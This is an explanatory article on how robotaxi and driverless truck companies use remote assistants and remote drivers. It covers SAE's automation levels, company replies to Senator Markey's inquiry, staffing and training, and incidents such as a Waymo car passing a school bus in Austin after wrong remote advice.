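# Remote assistants, remote drivers and technical supervisors in driverless fleets

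## What driverless cars need people for

Waymo and a handful of other companies run robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, on public roads in the United States. Some firms also run driverless trucks or shuttles. All of them still employ people who support the vehicles from a distance. In February 2026, US senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven of these companies to ask what those people do. His office concluded in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven rely on remote staff to get vehicles through difficult situations.

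An empty robotaxi on its way to collect a rider may come to a street that a road crew has closed without notice, with cones across the lane and no marked detour. The software finds no way past, so the car stops and sends a request to a person at a desk. That person looks at the scene through the car's cameras and sends back a path around the works. The car then drives the path itself and continues to the pick-up. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known to engineers as J3016, gives almost the same example. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, also gave the senator an "unusual road closure" as a typical reason for a truck to call on its staff.

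In the engineers' sense of the word, nobody at the desk drove the car.

### What counts as driving

SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, calls the moment-to-moment part of driving the *dynamic driving task*. It consists of steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying whatever is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. SAE's standard follows a scheme that J. A. Michon published in 1985, which divides driving into strategic effort (where to go, and when), tactical effort (such as whether to overtake and which lane to take) and operational effort (split-second corrections of wheel and brake). The dynamic driving task covers the tactical and operational effort but not the strategic.

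A remote person who suggests a path around traffic cones comes close to tactical planning, and here the line between assisting and driving is least clear. SAE International still counts the car as performing the whole driving task, because the person supplies only information or advice. The car still watches for hazards, such as a worker stepping out from behind a digger, and does all the steering and braking.

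An *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. Nearly every ADS works only within limits that its manufacturer has set, which can cover geography, speed, weather, daylight or the type of road. SAE International calls these limits the operational design domain. One example in its standard is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits often reflect what the technology can do, but a company may also set them for business reasons.

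The robotaxi at the closed street has met a situation that its ADS cannot manage, although the street is within its operating limits and nothing in the car has broken. SAE International's term for the help it needs is remote assistance, defined as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle, in response to an event, so that the trip can continue.

*Fallback* is the response to a more serious problem, either a failure that keeps the ADS from driving reliably or the car's departure from its operating limits. When the ADS performs the fallback, it brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In another of SAE International's examples, a driverless car in a city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks, and automatically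 summons help. With a worse fault, or on a worse stretch of road, the same car might stop in its lane. If the ADS itself stops working, for instance because the main and backup power both fail, a separate function of the vehicle can still bring it to a controlled halt. SAE International does not count this as fallback, because the ADS plays no part in it.

A stationary car is much less likely to hurt anyone than a moving one that can't handle the situation, but it can block a street, and somebody has to get it out of the way. During a large power cut in San Francisco, many robotaxis sat still in the middle of busy streets, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*.

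### Why a Level 4 car must be able to stop alone

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver performs at least part of the dynamic driving task and supervises any automation in use. From Level 3 up, the automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire task while engaged.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. A Level 3 system depends on a *fallback-ready user*, a person who need not watch the road but must respond when the system issues a "request to intervene". The system keeps driving for at least several seconds to give the person time to take over. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself, and its design assumes that no one will step in. A robotaxi's request for advice at a closed street therefore differs from a request to intervene, because the car's safety should not depend on the answer.

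Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, explained the difference between Levels 3 and 4 to Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media arm. A Level 3 car that detects a fault may sometimes pull onto the shoulder unaided, but it may not have that option on a bridge without a shoulder. A system that reaches a safe stop only some of the time stays at Level 3, because the standard has no fractional levels or "partial Level 4".

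In principle, the fallback-ready user could be a person at a desk, and SAE International allows for a driverless Level 3 vehicle with this arrangement. But someone would have to be ready to take over each car within seconds, and the data link would have to work at the moment something went wrong. If the cars can stop by themselves, an unanswered request causes little more than delay. Aurora told the senator that if no one responds to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

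Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that remote assistance keeps cars available for work, while responsibility for safety stays with the vehicle. On this view, frequent requests for help add expense but are not a sign of danger. The dangerous car is one that should request help but doesn't, because it is "driving confused without realizing it".

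Markey's office objects in its report that the companies assume a car can pull off the road and reach a minimal risk condition without guidance, when it may have asked for guidance because it was in trouble. The objection has some force, because an automation level describes what a feature is designed to do, not how reliably it does it. According to SAE International, the manufacturer assigns the level, and no practical test or set of tests can conclusively establish it. A Level 4 car that on some occasion fails to reach a safe stop is still Level 4, and only evidence about its performance can show how often that happens.

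The senator's office also suggests that frequent remote help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. Under J3016, remote advice does not change a car's level of automation. Wendling described a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. Wendling said the car is Level 3 if a person steers it past with a joystick, and Level 4 if a person sends instructions and the car makes the pass itself. The standard is a little more permissive, and gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that has parked itself after a failure and that a remote driver then brings back to its yard. But a Level 4 system may not rely on a person to perform the fallback.

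The office has a better case on vocabulary than it may realise. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it considers "cooperative" a better description of a vehicle that depends on outside parties for important functions.

### Robotaxis are Level 4, not Level 5

People often mistakenly put robotaxis at Level 5, presumably because an empty driver's seat looks like the top of the scale. Even official papers do this. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research services (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives "Roboter-Taxi" as an example of Level 5, but on the next page places the robotaxis that German manufacturers plan to launch at Level 4.

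The later page is right. Level 5 means that the automated driving system can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could, in any road conditions. A car that serves one mapped part of a city has operating limits, so it is Level 4 however well it drives there. SAE International gives a ride-hailing car restricted to a geofenced (digitally bounded) area as an example of Level 4, and warns against calling such vehicles "fully automated". Its public chart of the levels, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), lists a "local driverless taxi" below Level 5 and describes Level 5 as the same capability extended to all places and conditions.

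A higher automation level does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are simple, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder problem. Even a Level 5 car would stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

### Who perceives, decides, acts and stops

SAE International lists five kinds of human user: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, driverless operation dispatcher and remote assistant. The remote driver is a sub-type of driver, so a person steering from a desk is in the same category as one behind the wheel. The dispatcher checks that a driverless vehicle is ready, then puts it into service by engaging its ADS. The roles do not overlap, but one person can change roles during a trip.

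| Role | Who perceives the road | Who decides on the manoeuvre | Who acts | Who can stop the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the vehicle | Driver, with some help from the software at Levels 1 and 2 | Driver | Driver, sometimes jointly with the software | Driver |
| Remote driver | Remote driver, by direct sight or through cameras | Remote driver, who can overrule the ADS | Remote driver, from a distance | Remote driver |
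| Fallback-ready user (Level 3) | ADS; the user must notice alerts and obvious faults | ADS, until the user takes over | ADS, until the user takes over | User; the ADS in some situations |
| Passenger (Levels 4 and 5) | ADS | ADS | ADS | ADS; the passenger can ask for a stop |
| Driverless operation dispatcher | ADS | ADS; the dispatcher decides whether the car enters service | ADS | ADS; the dispatcher can ask for a stop |
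| Remote assistant | ADS; the assistant adds what the cameras show | ADS, with the assistant's advice | ADS | ADS; the standard gives the assistant no separate power |

A remote driver need not be far away. Someone who holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself is a remote driver, whether they are standing beside the car or sitting in the back seat. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, even if a driverless car acts on the announcement, because the officer only changes the conditions that the ADS detects.

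A driverless car may depend on a remote assistant to identify an object in its way. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The ADS does the driving throughout, but it proceeds because the assistant identified the bag.

The SAE International standard is least explicit about stopping. At Level 4, the ADS goes to a minimal risk condition when a user requests it, for example when a passenger pulls an emergency lever. It may delay handing over control if an abrupt handover would be hazardous. Remote assistants are also users, so the rule presumably covers them, but the standard does not specify any duty or authority for them to stop a car. German law does so for its own role, the technical supervisor.

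The definitions date from April 2021, when SAE International first separated remote assistance from remote driving in J3016. SAE has not published a revision since. The technically equivalent text from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also still the published edition, although ISO began a project to replace it in August 2023 and has given the planned successor a committee-draft number. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call J3016 the prevalent taxonomy and want it updated, but concede that a clearly better one is hard to devise.

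Other standards bodies define remote roles slightly differently. BSI (2023), the British standards institution, counts advice to a vehicle's occupants and other road users as remote assistance, whereas SAE International counts only advice to the vehicle. A draft of ISO's *Road Vehicles*, on remote support by humans, adds a "remote monitor", a role that J3016 does not include.

### The rest of the fleet's staff

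Much of the work around a driverless fleet is unrelated to advising vehicles on manoeuvres. SAE International groups this work under "fleet operations", which covers preparing vehicles, authorising trips, responding to customers and breakdowns, dealing with police and emergency services, and repairs. A remote assistant may also do some of these jobs. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, quoted by The Verge, Waymo said that its remote assistants carry out "simple vehicle occupancy or cleanliness checks" as well as suggesting paths around obstacles. In SAE International's terms, an assistant who looks through a cabin camera for a forgotten umbrella or a spilt drink is doing fleet operations, even if the next request concerns a closed street.

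A specially trained Waymo team in the United States responds to crashes, talks to the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team, not Waymo's ordinary remote assistants, could move a stopped vehicle.

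## Remote assistance: how a car asks for help and uses the answer

A remote assistant normally answers requests from the automated driving system (ADS) with information or advice, as SAE International defines the role in J3016. The advice may include a new goal, such as a different place to drop off a passenger.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles in the state, adopted almost the same definition in April 2026. Companies had complained that an earlier draft did not fit the role as the industry understands it, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, and the agency aligned its wording with J3016. The final text, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, also covers a person who alerts the ADS that it needs to go to a minimal risk condition, a function that J3016 does not give assistants.

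J3016 defines terms but prescribes no procedure. The closest thing to one is SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), a guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE's consortia arm. According to AutoVision News, the guide has three steps: the vehicle collects data, a trigger prompts a request, and the remote assistant responds.

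### What sets off a request

Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, explained the guide's main example to AutoVision News. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and a road crew has sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder. The ADS detects the lines and finds the right path, but it needs permission to take it because the car may not normally drive on a shoulder. The car sends its camera and sensor data to an assistant, who looks at the scene and confirms that the car may follow the lines.

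May Mobility's driverless shuttles send a request for help when they propose a driving choice that may take them outside their pre-approved behaviour, and the company built its whole remote assistance process around such cases. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave the senator the example of unusual traffic controls at a pick-up or drop-off point.

Waymo's cars send requests more readily, whenever more context might help in an ambiguous situation, even if the ADS can confidently proceed. Waymo calls this a "helpful safety redundancy". The AVSC guide ties triggers to circumstances the ADS cannot handle, so some of Waymo's requests presumably don't meet that standard. A company can therefore raise or lower its number of requests by changing the threshold for sending them, without any change in how well its cars drive.

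Sometimes a person, rather than the car, starts the contact. Tesla's riders can call for help and talk to Tesla staff over a two-way audio link. Since July 2026, California has required companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for lighter vehicles to certify that they run a dedicated emergency telephone line for police and firefighters. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and know the vehicle's situation.

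### Who takes the request, and what they see

Waymo sends each request to a free assistant who is certified to handle that type. Checking whether a rider has left the car requires less training than suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each level of certification has its own tools, and assistants' accounts open only the tools they have qualified to use. Assistants have no access to the system that enforces this limit. An exchange usually lasts a few seconds, after which the assistant returns to a common pool and may next help a car in another city.

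Tesla uses a queue in much the same way. Its software assigns the cases, and staff cannot connect to a car at will.

Companies disagree about whether anyone should watch the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, and says that its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that its staff, whom it calls tacticians, monitor the fleet. They take no part in a car's decisions until it sends a request.

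A good argument for Waymo's approach is that assistants who only answer requests don't have to watch the cars continuously. *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*, a Future Transport News article about a tutorial by the researchers Khastgir and Kim, reports that people are poor at sustained watching and that staff monitoring several video feeds are especially likely to lose alertness. The drawback is that no assistant will notice a car that is in trouble but has not sent a request, and Philip Koopman considers this failure the dangerous one.

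California closes part of this gap by requiring any company that wants to test cars without a driver to have a system that continuously monitors each car's status and communication link over a redundant network. That would reveal a dead link or a stopped car, but probably not a moving car that has misread the road.

Once connected, staff receive different data at different companies. Zoox shows its tacticians what the ADS perceives, including sound, and the actions it plans to take. Motional's staff get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but no video or sound from the cabin, so they could not do the occupancy checks that Waymo's assistants perform. May Mobility does not keep the raw data stream after a session ends. The California DMV now requires each company's *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, to describe the data shared with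 assistants and how it helps them understand the scene.

### The forms an answer takes

The simplest answer an assistant can give is a fact, such as that a rider has got out or that the object in the lane is an empty bag. After a collision, a Waymo car alerts staff so that someone can confirm what happened. The car should pull over whether or not the confirmation arrives.

The assistant can also approve a plan that the car has drawn up, which is the usual form of assistance at May Mobility and Motional. When a Motional car meets a confusing scene, it stops and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant accepts the plan or suggests another, such as making two lane changes in a row to get past a crowded drop-off area instead of waiting for the traffic to clear.

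In other cases the assistant draws the path. Waymo and Zoox both describe staff who suggest a route around an obstacle. Approving the car's plan is presumably quicker than drawing a path, and it limits the car to manoeuvres its own software has worked out. It may also make it easy for assistants to agree without checking carefully. No company has published figures showing which method produces fewer mistakes.

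Nuro, which develops driving software for other companies' vehicles, described its staff's contribution only as "limited, structured input". Aurora's specialists cannot drive a truck remotely, and the company compared them to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Tesla differs from the others because its staff may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at low speed. An assistant who does this becomes a remote driver.

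Motional's staff can also direct a car to move or to stop safely while they assess an unusual road condition or an emergency scene, though the ADS still carries out the manoeuvre. This power is close to the one in California's definition, and it goes further than advice in the everyday sense.

### While the car waits

While a car waits for an answer, the ADS still does all the driving. It keeps the car moving or stopped and continues to work on the problem using its sensor data. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", including signal travel both ways and the time the assistant takes to look and respond.

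Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an assistant answers. For instance, a delivery van blocking the lane may drive off, or a second look may settle what an object is. The claim is plausible because Waymo's cars have a low threshold for requesting help, and a car that could already proceed when it asked will often do so before getting an answer. But the company gave no percentage, and an early resolution is not necessarily correct.

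Motional's cars mostly stand still or move very slowly during remote assistance. If remote staff cannot solve the problem, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and Motional may send someone to it.

A lost connection should have much the same result as an unanswered request. Nuro's vehicles go to a safe state if they lose the link completely, and Motional's perform what the company calls a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which ends in a controlled stop. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If one of Waymo's centres fails, the system passes the work to another. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can take robotaxis out of service when too few people are available to answer, or transfer sessions between centres.

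All of this is how the companies say they designed their cars to behave. Their letters do not include test results for lost connections or counts of how often cars stopped in awkward places.

### Carrying out the answer and recording it

An assistant's answer may be out of date by the time it arrives, so the car checks it against current conditions before acting. May Mobility's ADS can reject, change or delay a suggestion. A Motional car will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the assistant advised. Waymo pointed the senator to a video in which an assistant suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road at the assistant's suggestion.

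With every software release, Waymo tests the car's ability to reject an assistant's guidance. The car does this best when its sensors can detect a physical hazard. Mistaken facts are harder for it to catch, and federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an assistant.

Every company that described its records in detail keeps a log of who gave what advice. Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and links the session to that person's user ID. If a truck crashes during a session, the company's safety organisation must analyse it. May Mobility writes each proposal to the vehicle's log and records its assistants' screens throughout the shift. Tesla audits selected sessions every week.

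Motional uses the records in development. A path that a person has reviewed, combined with the car's sensor data, can become training material for the ADS, so that the next car may not need help. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. It credits the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance.

The drop is large, but it is a change in shares, and Motional gave no totals. Suppose its staff handled 100 interactions in some period of 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other interactions stayed at ten, a 6% share would mean that obstacle requests had almost vanished and the total had fallen to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, 94 interactions would now concern something else. Because the figures fit both cases, they are good evidence that engineers removed one common cause of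 requests, but little evidence of how much help the cars need overall. Motional's cars also typically run with a person on board to supervise, as Markey's office points out, so their need for remote help may differ from that of an empty robotaxi.

### An industry guide and an outside audit

Aurora says it led the work on the AVSC guide because people kept confusing remote assistance with remote control. Much of the guide therefore distinguishes remote assistance from other roles. Choosing destinations or start times is dispatching, even if the same person does both jobs. Remote monitoring and customer support are also separate. Most importantly, remote assistants are not responsible for noticing danger and stepping in.

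In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against the guide. Its auditors spent several days at one of the centres, observing training and daily operations. They also examined whether the staff were providing remote assistance or driving remotely. According to Waymo, it was the first company to undergo such an audit, which confirmed that its policies and practices follow the guide.

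TÜV SÜD's examination of processes is useful evidence that Waymo's assistants do not drive the cars, which outsiders cannot easily check. It is weaker evidence of safety. Foldenauer told AutoVision News that the consortium tries to keep its best practices "very open so that anyone can use them", so a well-run company should not find this one hard to follow. A good process can also still produce wrong answers, and Waymo withheld the incident records that would show how often that happens.

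More detailed standards have begun to appear. ISO (2025) covers remote support for low-speed automated vehicles and sets limits on performance and delay, logging requirements and test procedures. In August 2026 the AVSC added a second guide, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), on how companies should train, qualify and assess assistants; both AVSC guides are voluntary. Future Transport News had previously reported that no global standards had been agreed for any of this.

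### Hiring, certification and shifts

Companies consider driving history when they hire remote assistants, although the job involves no driving. Aurora and Waymo review the last five years of an applicant's driving record, and Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers for the role. Tesla wants at least three years with a US licence and prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing. May Mobility asks for experience in remote operations and prefers applicants with a degree in a related field. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition.

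Motional's training takes about 60 days and moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to supervised live work. May Mobility begins with several days of intensive instruction and simulation. Trainees who pass an assessment move on to supervised work with live vehicles, first off public roads and then on them.

Waymo's remote assistants practise on recordings of real events and must pass a certification test for each type of request before handling it live. They recertify every six months. Waymo measures how often they are right and how long they take, and an assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately until they complete remedial training. Every three months, 45% of the assistants take a random drug and alcohol test.

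Four companies described their working hours. Motional, Nuro and Zoox did not.

| Company | Shift | Breaks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk; four days on and three off, then three on and four off |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, of which 6 hours 55 minutes active | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
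| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two breaks of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch; at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | 9 hours, for example 5 am to 2 pm | Assistants may log out when tired, and the system reassigns their work |

Aurora's staff average an ordinary 42 hours a week, but their shifts are by far the longest. Whether that matters depends on how busy they are. Khastgir and Kim warn that too much work leads to stress and mistakes, while too little leads to boredom and lapses, and they consider research on remote operations still limited. No company gave the senator error rates by hour of shift, which would show more directly whether long shifts lead to more mistakes.

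### Senator Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

Markey asked how often cars call on remote staff, per mile or per trip, and in what share of cases a person's input changes the car's driving plan. None of the seven companies gave either number, and his office accuses them of hiding how autonomous their vehicles are.

May Mobility replied that companies do not measure these things in a standard way, so the figures would be misleading. Waymo treated its figures as trade secrets. It added that the raw number of requests is "not material" to how well the ADS performs, because so many requests resolve without an answer. It also said that requests per mile have fallen considerably.

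Waymo is right that the raw number of requests can mislead, because a company whose cars send requests freely would look worse than one whose cars seldom do, even though the second might be more dangerous. But the senator also asked for the share of cases in which human input changed the plan, a measure that leaves out requests that resolve by themselves, and Waymo declined to answer that too. May Mobility's complaint is a reason for a regulator to define a common measure. California's safety-case rules for remote operations do not define one. They require companies to describe triggers, response times and delays, but not to report the number of requests.

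The use of staff abroad is more contentious. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. About half of the roughly 70 on duty at any time work there. The other six companies told the senator's office that they use only US-based staff.

Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to hold a Philippine driving licence. Markey's office objects first that this is no substitute for passing a US exam on US road rules. Waymo replies that the assistants train on the road rules where the cars operate, must have good English (level B2 on the European scale) and never handle the most complex cases, which go to its US team.

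According to the office's own footnotes, Motional employs a few assistants who cannot get a US licence because of a physical disability. The office treats this as a different matter from Waymo's policy. It is different, but it suggests that a licence is less essential than knowing the rules of the road. Waymo could meet much of the objection by having its overseas staff take the written part of a US driving exam. Its letter mentions training and certification tests but not that exam.

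Security is the other concern. When Markey's office opened the inquiry, it warned that hostile actors might physically seize a centre abroad and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo points to its restricted buildings, hardware-based logins and encrypted links, and to the car's ability to refuse unsafe guidance. Markey's office also argues that distance slows the connection. Waymo's signals do take longer to reach the Philippines than its US centres, but the company says the network matters more than distance.

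If an assistant's tools work as Waymo describes, "driver-like control" overstates what they allow. An intruder could still send bad suggestions to many cars, or leave requests unanswered so that cars sat in the road. The harm from bad suggestions would depend on how reliably the cars reject them. An intruder who seized a centre in Arizona could do the same things, so the case against a centre in the Philippines depends on whether a foreign site is easier to attack and harder for US authorities to protect.

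Waymo says that it needs a mix of local and international staff to run a worldwide service around the clock. The truck developer Bot Auto instead markets itself on a promise to use only US-based assistants. In FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*, Omar Villarreal of the Texas Department of Public Safety welcomes this because miscommunication or a poor connection can waste time in an emergency. Waymo addresses that concern with a US-based team that deals with the police after a crash.

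Lawmakers have started to choose between these positions. California's final rules require remote assistants to hold a valid driver's licence, but the state dropped a plan to require a special permit as well, so only remote drivers need one, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act would require all remote assistants for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported in May. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the companies' practices, and his office has promised a bill on where assistants work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report.

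## When the advice is wrong: the vehicle's power to refuse

The seven companies' letters differ in what they promise about the automated driving system (ADS) ignoring dangerous or outdated advice from a remote assistant, although Markey's office found the same assurance in all of them. Zoox made the broadest promise, that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Nuro and Aurora made similar but shorter promises. Waymo's main claim covers only "path suggestions that are unsafe", although the company adds elsewhere that the ADS can refuse any guidance it considers unsafe. Tesla's letter contains no plain promise of refusal. It lists conditions for a remote command, such as a stationary car at the start, limits on speed and acceleration, and a good connection, but a command can meet all of these and still be a mistake.

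Only Motional told the senator that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near-miss. Waymo treated that question as confidential in its letter of 17 February 2026. Five weeks earlier, one of its cars in Austin, Texas, had acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant and driven past a school bus that was picking up children.

### What the car checks before it acts

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes three ways an assistant can influence a car's path. The assistant can confirm which lane a row of cones closes, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car keeps checking the scene after the assistant responds, and it may still stop. If it can't continue, Waymo sends roadside staff to drive it away.

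In the company's video, the car held back before the cyclist had reached the suggested path, so the ADS must have predicted where the cyclist was going. That is a more demanding check than detecting an obstacle already in the way. But the assistant's suggestion was good, only a few seconds early, and the car followed it once the road was clear. The video is evidence that the car can time a sound suggestion safely, but it doesn't show how the car responds to an unsound one.

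Another of Waymo's examples shows why a car can't simply refuse anything unusual. A truck needs to get through a narrow, blocked street. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but an assistant guides the car across one to make room, and the street clears. In the industry guide's main example, where painted lines lead onto a road's shoulder, the assistant also permits an exception to the car's usual rules. A car that rejected every such suggestion would get little use out of remote assistance, so the check presumably has to be strict about collisions and more lenient about rules.

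### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the Austin case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (March 2026). At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to stay stopped. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

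An empty Waymo car came the other way, in the left eastbound lane, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle went by in the lane to its right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car moved off and passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hit.

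Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. The first two questions matter less than the office suggests. Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Signals between Waymo's cars and its US centres typically take about 150 milliseconds each way, according to the company. The car had already stopped for the bus, and other vehicles went past before the assistant answered, so a delay of that size can hardly explain the mistake. The NTSB has not yet answered why the car followed the advice.

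Waymo's cars had been passing Austin's school buses since the previous autumn, but for a different reason, which the company explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release deployed widely in September 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way. Waymo put a fix into all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

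On Oltorf Street, by contrast, the car stopped, stayed stopped and sent the right question. The November fix instructs the ADS not to prioritize getting out of the way over waiting for the bus, but it could not correct an assistant who said that the signals were off.

The violations continued after the fix. The Austin school district reported five more in November (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In December, Waymo tested its software on the district's own buses. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in all (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*).

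Little is public about what Waymo changed in its remote assistance after 12 January. The only remedy in the NTSB's account is the recall, which came before that date. Under Waymo's general policy, the assistant would have lost certification until they retrained, but that doesn't stop another assistant from misreading a bus. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after the fix. Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but police and bus cameras don't catch every violation,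 and the count would mean more if we knew how many school buses the cars met.

The NTSB still labels its account preliminary and has not determined a probable cause. Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so it may not appear until 2027 or later.

### A red light in San Francisco

One morning in January 2024, a Waymo car waiting at an intersection in San Francisco moved off on a red light. Accounts published two months later traced the error to a remote assistant. As the car entered the intersection, it detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the stationary car, without touching it. Waymo's crash report to NHTSA (2024) described these events but did not mention remote assistance.

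If those accounts are right, the car accepted a wrong answer about a traffic signal and then, seconds later, responded correctly to a vehicle. The check for physical danger worked, but only after the car was in the intersection, and the rider still fell.

### Which mistakes a car can catch

A car can reject advice only if it has independent evidence that the advice is wrong. Its sensors provide that evidence when a suggested path would hit a cyclist. But when the question is, for example, whether a bus's signals are active, the car may have only the uncertain reading that made it request help.

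| Mistake in the advice | What the car can check it against | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| The path runs into a person, vehicle or solid object | Its own sensors | Good |
| The scene has changed since the assistant looked | Its sensors, if the change is physical | Good for a moving cyclist, poorer for a sign or signal |
| The path crosses a hazard that is hard to recognise, such as floodwater | Its own judgement, which may be wrong in the same way | Uncertain |
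| The assistant misreads a sign, signal or rule | Often only the uncertain reading behind the request | Poor |

The car can also misjudge visible hazards. In 2026, NHTSA announced a recall because Waymo's software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Another NHTSA recall notice concerned cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. There is no indication that remote assistants played a part in any of these recalls, but a car that misreads a flooded road or a police officer by itself is unlikely to correct an assistant who makes the same mistake.

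Deferring to the assistant can also be reasonable. Waymo has not published how its cars weigh an answer, but an invented example shows the logic. Suppose a car puts the chance that a bus's signals are active at 60%, and assistants answer this question correctly 99 times out of 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to about 1.5%. Trusting the assistant then looks sensible, though the car will occasionally pass a loading bus. If the car's first estimate had been 95%, the same "No" would leave a 16% chance that the signals are active, and the car should stay where it is. A car that moves off after every "No" ignores its own earlier estimate.

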